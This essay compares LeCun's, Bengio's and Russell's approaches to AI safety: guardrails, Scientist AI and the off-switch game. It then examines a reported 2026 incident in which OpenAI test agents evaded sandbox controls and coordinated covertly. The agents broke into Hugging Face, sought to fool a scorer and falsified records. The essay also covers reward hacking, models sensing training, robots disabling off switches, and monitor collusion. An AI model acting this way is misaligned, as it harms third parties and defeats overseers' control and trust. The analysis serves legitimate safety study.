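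LeCun compared these guardrails to the instincts of animals. Many species evolved a drive to look after their young, and as a side effect they sometimes protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. The example is less comforting than he intended, because an instinct to care can cover some creatures and miss others for no good reason, as when people dote on cats but eat pigs.

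The two men agree less than LeCun's post suggests. Both want to build concern for people into AI, but LeCun also wants AI to submit to people, which Hinton thinks won't last. A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get her out of bed at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or whether it gets an injection. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that Hinton would rather have AI mothers than AI assistants, because people can dismiss an assistant but not their own mother. LeCun wants assistants largely because people can dismiss them.

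The two guardrails can also conflict. A machine that always obeyed would help a user poison somebody, while one that always acted on empathy might take away the user's cigarettes. Under LeCun's formula, the weight given to each guardrail would decide such cases, so someone would have to choose the weights in advance for situations that nobody has thought of.

Neither man has explained how to build the drive. Hinton said he did not know how to do it technically but that researchers had to work on it, Entrepreneur reported. LeCun's low-level rules are much easier to build, because a robot can learn to recognise an arm, a knife and a person, and engineers can test it with dummies. Such rules could make a household robot about as safe as other dangerous machines in the home. They offer little protection against a machine that gives financial advice to millions of people or designs new drugs,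 because it could do enormous harm without touching anybody.

### Asking for a proof

A different programme, which its supporters call guaranteed safe AI, starts from similar parts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with Bengio and Russell among the co-authors. Their system has a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier has to produce a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may concern a probability, for example that

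P(unacceptable outcome | plan, world model) ≤ 1 in a million

LeCun's planner chooses the available plan that scores best on its objectives. If every plan has a high predicted harm, it takes the least bad one, unless the designers have made some guardrails absolute. A system that requires proof that a plan is safe would reject them all and fall back on an action that engineers had already shown to be safe. Standing still is often a good fallback, but it would be dangerous for a robot holding a pan of burning oil.

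A proof also protects against a clever planner better than a low cost does. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but a simple program can check one mechanically, so people could use a proof from a machine they did not trust.

But the proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the world model gives the child no chance of opening the bottle, or the specification covers only injuries that the robot causes directly, the verifier can prove that plan C is safe. A proof rules out errors in the reasoning from the model to the conclusion, but the model may still be wrong, and the designers may have left something important out of the specification.

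Requiring proof makes such gaps easier to find, because people have to write the specification in a form others can inspect. It also makes the approach harder to use with a JEPA. To prove that a plan keeps children safe, someone has to know which numbers in the representation stand for a child, which is the same difficulty Byrnes raised about ratings. The programme looks most promising where engineers already have good mathematical models, as they do for power grids and aircraft controls, but nobody has a comparable model of a kitchen, let alone a society.

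### What experiments have tested

LeCun's claim about guardrails has had little direct testing. When V-JEPA 2 planned the robot arm's movements, its objective included no penalty for harming anyone, so its successes don't show whether guardrails would keep such a machine safe.

The closest work comes from robotics. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a safety filter on a world model's internal representation. The filter monitors the commands a robot arm receives from another program or a person with a remote control, and intervenes when it predicts a failure. It kept the arm from spilling the contents of a bag, an accident that is very hard to define by hand in terms of positions and angles. This supports LeCun's view that a machine can check its actions against a learned model of what will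 happen.

*Uncertainty-Aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a follow-up by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, deals with something close to plan C. They warn that such a filter can confidently classify an unfamiliar danger as safe, because the world model's training data did not include that danger. They therefore estimate how uncertain the world model is and steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations, a version of the penalty on novelty that Byrnes discussed. This suits a robot arm that handles a few objects, since it can do its job in familiar situations, but a machine meant to make discoveries cannot avoid the unfamiliar in the same way.

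No published experiment appears to test LeCun's claim at scale. Such a test would need a planner that can form long, unexpected plans in an open environment, a full set of guardrails, and people trying hard to find plans the guardrails miss. Researchers could run smaller versions now, for example by gradually increasing a planner's search time and recording how often the plan it rates best does harm that the guardrail did not predict. If that rate stayed low as search time increased, LeCun would have much better evidence than he has today.

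## Should the machine have goals of its own?

LeCun's planner looks for the plan that scores best on objectives people wrote, so it will also find plans that exploit mistakes in those objectives. Bengio instead wants a machine that answers questions and has no goals in the world, and Russell wants one that tries to satisfy people's preferences while treating them as uncertain.

### Intelligence without goals

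Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an agent needs three things to be dangerous. The first is intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it. The second is affordances, their term for the ways an agent can act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has none. The third is goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that learned only to label photographs accurately has no preference about what they show.

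They think that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals, and can act only by giving probabilities. It has two parts:

- The world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. The theories are statements about causes and effects that people can read, unlike the lists of numbers in a JEPA.
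- The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true.

Bengio and his co-authors separate the world model from the inference machine because it is often much easier to state how something works than to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Go programs became superhuman by training on games they generated from the rules. The inference machine would similarly train on cases generated by the world model, as well as on real data. Physics also has short rules, but medicine and politics may not, and a world model of either would be much harder to learn.

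### Averaging over theories

The training target is Bayesian, which means that the system should weigh every theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

The second factor gives simple theories more initial weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' predictions:

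P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a robot is about to leave a bottle of cleaning fluid on a low shelf. Under one theory, which has a probability of 70 per cent, the child in the house can't open such bottles and the risk of poisoning is 1 per cent. Under another, which has a probability of 30 per cent, the child can open them and the risk is 50 per cent. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 50, or about 16 per cent. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 1 per cent, and the robot might leave the bottle there.

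Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues think more computing power makes agents more dangerous, but they expect it to bring this network closer to the single answer that is correct given the data and the theories' initial weights. That answer could still be wrong about the world. They acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

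### What people write and what is true

A language model learns to continue what people write, including their lies and their wish to stay alive. Scientist AI's designers want to avoid this by changing the training data. They would record most text as a claim that somebody made, with its source and date, and state as fact only things like measurements, proofs and the output of programs. The system would then have to estimate whether each claim is true.

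If ten thousand web pages say that a herb cures cancer, a language model learns that people often write this about the herb. Scientist AI would look for the best explanation of the pages, which might be that the herb works or that people make money by selling it. It would treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about what authors write, and would have no reason to imitate the robot. This is a promising answer to the worry that machines could acquire human drives from human writing.

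Most data outside mathematics and science consist of claims, so a system trained on them would get little direct practice at judging whether claims are true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the system to consider a claim's truth as one possible explanation for why somebody made it. They accept that researchers still have to test whether this works. They also state what sorting the data must achieve, but don't give a complete algorithm for it. That is a large gap, because a sorting program that classified propaganda as measurement would introduce errors into every system trained on its output.

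### Could a predictor acquire goals?

Even a machine that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on the answers. Suppose a trusted system predicts that a bank will probably collapse. Customers withdraw their money, and the bank collapses. If the system had predicted that the bank was safe, customers would have left their money in it and it would have survived. Either prediction would have been accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. A system rewarded when its published predictions turn out to be accurate could also learn to make the world easier to predict.

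The proposed remedy, which Bengio's group calls consequence-invariant training, is to train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers. The predictor would also keep no memory between questions. Users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. If several predictions would each come true if given, a separate program would choose between them using rules that people can inspect.

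Bengio and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how badly they do on the training objective, R is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that R and C are small is hard, and according to the paper, nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

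The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. The paper describes a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000).

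That number is only an illustration, and it is so small because it assumes independence, which the theorem does not. A predictor that had never learned that emotional dependence is harmful could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one gap. And if the training data didn't reveal the harm, even a predictor that reasoned perfectly from the data would miss it. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it measures danger by what such a predictor would expect.

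### Checking other machines

Scientist AI could also check the actions of machines that do have goals. Bengio's group calls this a guardrail too, although it filters another system's actions and is not a cost inside a planner. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the patch's effects, and a separate layer compares the estimates with safety limits that people set in advance. That layer can then allow the patch, ask for more checks or human approval, or choose a safer action.

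This check could handle vague rules better than a fixed penalty does. Under a rule such as "do not endanger children", the predictor evaluates an action against several plausible meanings of the rule and can block it even if it is dangerous under only one. Bengio and colleagues say the predictor must be at least as capable as the machine it checks, or the machine may find a way to evade it.

People still have to define harm. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that an imperfect definition is good enough here because only the guardrail uses it, and the predictor isn't trained to pursue or avoid the harm. That is reasonable for a machine that answers questions. But an agent searching for plans that pass the check would be searching for loopholes in the definition,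 and a capable one might find them.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero wants AI to be a global public good. In late November 2026, its research page listed no released system, only papers, including a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and an experimental study of existing language models.

The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they also learned to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used one kind in training and sometimes use the other when running a finished model. A model could therefore have a clue about whether it was in training, and might behave well only then. The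 study is useful evidence about language models, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI would avoid this problem.

In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said it needed to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. Until LawZero publishes the results, nobody outside the organization can judge whether the predictor would be as accurate as a leading language model. In the short term, Bengio's group plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails. This would be quicker but offer weaker assurances, because those models learned by imitating people.

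### The exchange after Delhi

Bengio and LeCun spoke at the Delhi summit's research symposium in February 2026. According to Panda, Bengio compared Scientist AI to the laws of physics, which yield predictions regardless of the consequences, with people deciding how to use them. LeCun proposed machines that plan their actions within guardrails.

In an exchange after the summit, LeCun objected that everything useful has an objective, and that language models are unsafe because they have none. Bengio answered that his objection is to hidden goals, and that people can later use a predictor to build an agent.

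Part of this disagreement is about the word "objective". A weather forecasting program has a training objective, which is to minimize its errors, and it is useful even though it doesn't prefer sunshine to rain. Any learning machine needs a training objective, as LeCun says, but Bengio is right that it doesn't also need preferences about what happens in the world.

LeCun and Bengio also give nearly opposite explanations of what is wrong with language models. LeCun thinks a model that produces one word at a time has no objective that could keep it within limits. Bengio thinks it can pick up goals that nobody chose, by imitating people and learning to win their approval. Both could be right, because a model may have no written objective for engineers to inspect and still behave as if it had one, as the shutdown experiments suggest.

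Both men want to separate the part of the machine that predicts from the part that decides, and to write its goals down where people can check them. They would also allow an action only after its consequences have been predicted. V-JEPA 2 learned only to predict, so by Bengio's definition it had no goals until the researchers attached a planner and gave it a picture of the result they wanted.

They still disagree about when to build the agent. LeCun would include a planner and built-in drives from the start and correct their faults along the way. Bengio would first build a predictor that people can trust, then use it to study whether a superintelligent agent can be made safe. He doesn't permanently rule out such an agent, and the 2025 paper says that people might need one to defend themselves against a machine that had escaped control.

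### Turning a predictor into an agent

The obvious objection to Bengio's plan is that users won't wait. Anyone with a good predictor can write a short program that does the following.

1. Ask which action would be most likely to achieve a goal.
2. Carry out the action.
3. Add what happened to the next question.
4. Repeat until the goal is reached.

The predictor still has no goals, but the whole system is an agent and could be dangerous. If asked how somebody could most reliably make a million dollars by Friday, an honest predictor might describe a fraud. For many goals, it might correctly predict that a plan would be more likely to succeed if nobody could stop the system.

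Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of misuse. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for harm, and they call for security measures, laws and treaties. The check works only while somebody responsible controls the software. A thief who copied the predictor could leave out the check, and so could anyone if LawZero released the predictor openly. The 2026 paper's safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor.

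So the objection is correct that a predictor without goals does not prevent other people from building agents. Companies would also have strong commercial reasons to build them, since customers will pay for a machine that does the work. But an agent built around an honest predictor would be better than one that had picked up its goals by accident, because its owner could read the goal in the outer program and ask the predictor directly what a plan would do to other people. These checks would help protect other people only if the owner wanted to behave well.

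### The off-switch game

Russell would still build an agent, but one that is uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game*, which he wrote with three colleagues (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), analyses a robot that is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting its owner, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it continue or switch it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for its owner, but she knows more than it does about how good the action would be for her.

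In an example with invented numbers, the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to its owner and 0.4 to it being worth −10. The owner never makes a mistake.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by asking and would lose 4 by disabling the switch and acting. In the coffee example, being switched off was only an obstacle, but here it stops the robot from doing something bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner is perfectly rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

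The result depends on why the owner presses the switch. If lightning were as likely to turn the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would learn nothing from being turned off, and waiting would never improve on the better of its other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

Real owners make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

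0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is better than acting at once, which is worth 2, only if *e* is below 0.4. The paper's example of an unreliable owner is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a driverless car, which should not offer the child a big red off switch.

People tend to be more careful when more is at stake, so besides a fixed error rate, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use a formula that makes serious mistakes rarer. With one setting, the owner would wrongly allow an action worth −1 about 45 per cent of the time, and one worth −10 about 12 per cent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

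### When the machine has learned enough

A robot that watches its owner for long enough will become less uncertain. If *q* is its probability that the action is good, and *q* is above one half, the calculation above gives a simple rule. The robot asks only if

e < 1 − q

The robot defers to its owner only while her chance of being wrong is lower than its estimate of its own. If it is 99 per cent confident that its action is right, acting at once is worth 9.8 and asking an owner who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 9.4, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

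If the robot's confidence about what its owner wants is justified, she is better off when it ignores the off switch. But the robot may be 99 per cent sure and wrong. Suppose its designers never included the possibility that she minds where it leaves cleaning fluid. It could watch her for years and grow more certain of the wrong preferences. She would need the switch most in that case, and the robot would have the least reason to let her use it. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an article with that title on the website Arbital.

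Russell and his co-authors gave a partial reply in the 2016 paper. Even a robot that knows its owner's preferences perfectly may lack a fact that she has, so it can still have a reason to listen to her. They also advised designers to make the robot represent its uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Making the robot as unsure as possible wouldn't solve the problem, since it then couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing.

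This is good advice, but it doesn't help an owner whose robot is already confidently wrong. Bengio's predictor has a similar weakness, because averaging over many theories gives little protection if all of them leave out the same danger.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about its owner's wishes only from what she does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn her wishes from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act. It could do this even if its only goal was to do what was best for her.

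## Would there be time to correct mistakes?

A robot that is confidently wrong about its owner's wishes does limited harm if somebody notices early and can still repair it. LeCun expects engineers to have time to make such repairs. In July 2025 he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that human-level AI is "not going to be an event" (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). He expects many small steps, beginning with machines at the level of a rat or a cat, which would leave "some time to figure out how to make those systems safe". His argument has four premises.

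1. Progress towards human level will be gradual.
2. Animal-level machines will come first and reveal the faults of later ones.
3. Engineers will find and repair those faults, as they did with jet engines.
4. If a dangerous machine appears anyway, well-behaved machines will stop it.

The argument also assumes that progress won't speed up sharply once machines can do AI research themselves.

### How slow is gradual?

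LeCun doubts that superintelligence is imminent, and the record of past predictions supports him. In Delhi in February 2026, he said that with each new approach to AI, people had claimed a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years, and that they had been wrong four or five times in 70 years (French Tech Journal, *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit*). In July 2025, he estimated that it would take at least five years, and probably longer, even to be on a good path to human-level AI. Deepali (2026), in *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit*, reports that he expects no dramatic tipping point.

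The failed predictions show that experts are bad at forecasting AI, which is also a reason not to count on a long wait. LeCun himself has changed his mind about language models and mathematics.

Gradual progress can still be fast. Suppose a company needs six months to find and repair a fault. If its machines double in ability every three years, they will be about 12 per cent more capable by the time the repair is ready. If they double every four months, they will be almost three times as capable, and the repair may no longer work. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, so gradual progress helps only if engineers can make repairs faster than the machines change.

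### Jet engines and airliners

LeCun told Thompson that designing safe objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", but he thinks engineers can solve it. He said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner you board is to blow up. Flying became that safe because engineers spent decades making engines and aircraft more reliable.

The history of aviation supports part of this. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. Manufacturers learned from the result and built better aircraft. AI developers can also test their systems before release and study what went wrong afterwards. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI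 models for dangerous abilities, wants companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents. METR also wants them to investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Involving outsiders would bring AI closer to aviation, where airlines don't investigate their own crashes alone.

Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because they carry little risk of major harm. But approval before release wouldn't cover accidents while a company is still testing a model. In aviation, even an experimental airliner needs permission to fly. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety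 team, resigned and called for AI laboratories to operate like nuclear plants. Nuclear plants are a better comparison than airliners in one respect, because an accident during a test can harm people far outside the building.

The risk of a single flight is also a misleading measure for software that people use constantly. If an assistant had a one in ten million chance of causing serious harm on each task, and people gave such assistants a billion tasks a day, the assistants would cause serious harm about 100 times a day.

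A bigger difference is that a machine that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only during the test, whereas a fuselage cracks in a tank much as it would in the sky. LawZero's experiments with language models have already raised this possibility. Engineers can also learn from a failure only if they survive it. The Comet crashes killed everyone on board, but other people could still ground the remaining aircraft and find the cause. If a machine took control permanently, nobody could repair the next version.

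Competition can undermine testing even in a regulated industry. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a new Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators around the world grounded it. Grounding worked because regulators knew where the aircraft were and could forbid airlines to fly them, but nobody can withdraw an AI model this way once thousands of people have downloaded it.

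### What a cat-level machine would reveal

Animal-level machines could reveal some important faults. Suppose a household robot gets a penalty for every dirty plate its camera can see, and it learns to push the plates behind the sofa. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a good score in a way its designers didn't intend. A robot with the intelligence of a cat could do this, and its owner would find the plates. Engineers could then correct the penalty and learn how planning systems exploit such mistakes.

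But a cat-level robot that never deceived its owner or cheated on a test would provide little evidence about whether a human-level one would, because doing so takes language and some understanding of people. A cat-level robot can't tell its owner that it has washed the plates when it hasn't, read a scientific paper about the test it is taking, persuade other robots to help it cheat, or work out when its owner will be away. As Tarsney's argument about power suggests, a weak machine may also behave well simply because it has little to gain from misbehaving.

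The order of development is a more immediate problem for LeCun. Language models became good at mathematics before any robot could move like a cat, so dangerous abilities that depend on language and code can also arrive before animal-level intelligence. He can reply that such systems aren't human-level, and that machines built to his design would have to reach animal-level intelligence first. That may be true of AMI Labs' machines, but it doesn't give anyone more time to make other companies' models safe.

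### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, language-model agents developed without first going through an animal-level stage broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, running with reduced safeguards.

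Each agent had to attack a particular program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. Although OpenAI had meant to isolate most of the agents from one another, they found a way to leave messages in a shared internal system. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198 previously unsolved ones.

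METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and gave each other orders. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Many hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

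The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused. One called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" and left, and some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

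The dates are useful for judging LeCun's argument, because they show how much warning OpenAI had.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI repairs the system, which erases the messages, and resumes testing. The agents set up a new board |
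| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the intrusion |

The behaviour developed gradually, as LeCun's first premise would suggest, but slow progress gives people time to correct a fault only if they recognise it and repair its cause. The break-in came sixty days after the first note and about six weeks after OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem. But the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The July repair fixed the damaged system but not the agents' tendency to communicate and cheat, so they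 started again within days.

Parts of the story remain uncertain. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period under investigation and could remove information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report noted. METR had far too much material for people to read, so it gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Platformer quotes the investigators as warning that they couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them in some of its analysis.

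### Leaky sandboxes or bad behaviour?

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incident. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the isolated computers meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

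There is good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented this one. It later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same test, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly familiar lessons, such as isolating any computer that runs untrusted code and protecting passwords. It describes the attacker's speed and independence as new, but not its techniques.

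LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is much weaker. OpenAI asked them to attack test programs, and one agent wrote that the task did not include Hugging Face. It would be more accurate to say that the agents pursued the good scores their training had rewarded. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, supported a similar reading before METR's report came out. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

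But that version supports Russell, whose coffee robot could also do harm without malice. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Better sandboxes would have contained these agents but wouldn't have made them behave well in a customer's office, where an agent needs email and internet access to be useful.

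LeCun could still argue that his machines would be different, since they would check each plan against a guardrail. An accurate guardrail against breaking into other people's computers would have ruled out the attack. The incident doesn't refute that argument, but it shows that developers can leave existing safeguards switched off, and they could do the same with LeCun's guardrails.

Hinton sees the incident as part of a trend. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* reports that he grouped it with two cases in which agents from Anthropic and Meta had also reached outside systems during tests. Those two fit LeCun's explanation better, because they began with mistakes people made in setting up the tests. Fei-Fei Li, who runs the AI company World Labs, asked for "science, not science fiction" at the same event, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused people who repeatedly predict catastrophe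 of trying to stifle free software.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further than Hinton and wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was a personal impression, and nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The agents wanted to cheat on a test, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, they gained control of computers as a means to an unrelated goal, as instrumental convergence predicts, and they did so outside a fictional scenario.

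The agents' attempts to falsify evidence are a more serious problem for the comparison with aircraft, because investigators can learn from a plane crash when the plane hasn't altered its own flight recorder. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what a command had done. The examples METR found were small and easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer.

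### Good machines against bad ones

LeCun's fallback argument, which he made in the 2019 debate, is that a machine built to stop a dangerous one would always win. The Hugging Face incident is a real but limited test of this claim.

AI did help Hugging Face defend itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model helped sort security alerts, which led staff to the intrusion. They then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and finished in hours a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. But safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked this analysis, because they couldn't distinguish somebody studying an attack from somebody carrying one out. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers.

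This supports the modest claim that AI can help defenders keep up, but not LeCun's claim that the defender would win every time. The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend before the company shut them out. Safeguards meant to make machines safer also restricted the defenders more than the attackers. Hugging Face said this wasn't an argument against safeguards, and developers could reduce the problem by giving security teams special access in advance.

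The guards also must not join the systems they are guarding against. Suppose a dangerous plan has to get past three monitors, each of which misses one in ten such plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one plan in a thousand. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they all miss the same plans, so together they still miss one in ten. The agents at OpenAI were mostly copies of one model, and most of them joined the attack when others invited them. Some refused, which shows that copies don't always act alike, but there were too few of them to stop the attack.

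This matters more as developers rely more on AI to check AI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra said that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role in keeping later systems safe. Having people check everything a machine does will slow the work down, but ending those checks may give the machine the chance to take over. Monitors from different developers, with different training and no way to communicate with the agents they watch, would be a better defence than more copies of the same model.

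### Why progress might not stop at human level

Once one human-level machine existed, there could soon be thousands of copies, each starting with everything the original had learned. Each could also work faster than a person. At 50 times human speed, it would do about a year's thinking in a week. So even if no single copy were more intelligent than a person, the group could do things that no human team could.

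METR found that by sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, the July agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time. They also got in each other's way and argued over shared equipment, so a thousand copies don't get a thousand times as much done as one.

Machines might also design better successors. Suppose the first human-level system takes 12 months to design a better one, which takes 6 months to design the next, which takes 3. If the intervals kept halving, any number of generations would take less than 24 months in total. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intervals could be 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down even though machines were doing the work. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, though limits on chips and electricity would eventually stop the intervals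 from halving.

According to an index of AI-led research work that Anthropic published in September 2026, its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The company also reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

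A simple formula shows why these two findings are compatible. If machines take over a fraction *f* of the work and do it *k* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, a machine that did that part instantly would make the whole process only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, machines would have to take over at least half of the work. If they took over 90 per cent of it and did each task ten times as fast, the whole process would be about 5.3 times as fast.

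So slow progress at 26 per cent is weak evidence that progress will stay slow at 90 per cent. LeCun is right that no takeoff has happened yet, and the remaining work may be the hardest to automate, because it includes choosing which experiments to run and waiting for their results. But he also expects AI to accelerate science, and he gives no strong reason why AI research would be an exception. If it isn't, the time between generations of AI systems will shrink while the systems become harder to check.

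### Pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". It withdrew the main model from use and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Its new rules require monitoring capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

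These are sensible repairs that address the cause as well as the leak, but they didn't end the problem. On 20 September, another agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. This time OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's faster response is a point in favour of trial and error, but another agent getting out so soon is a reason not to rely on it.

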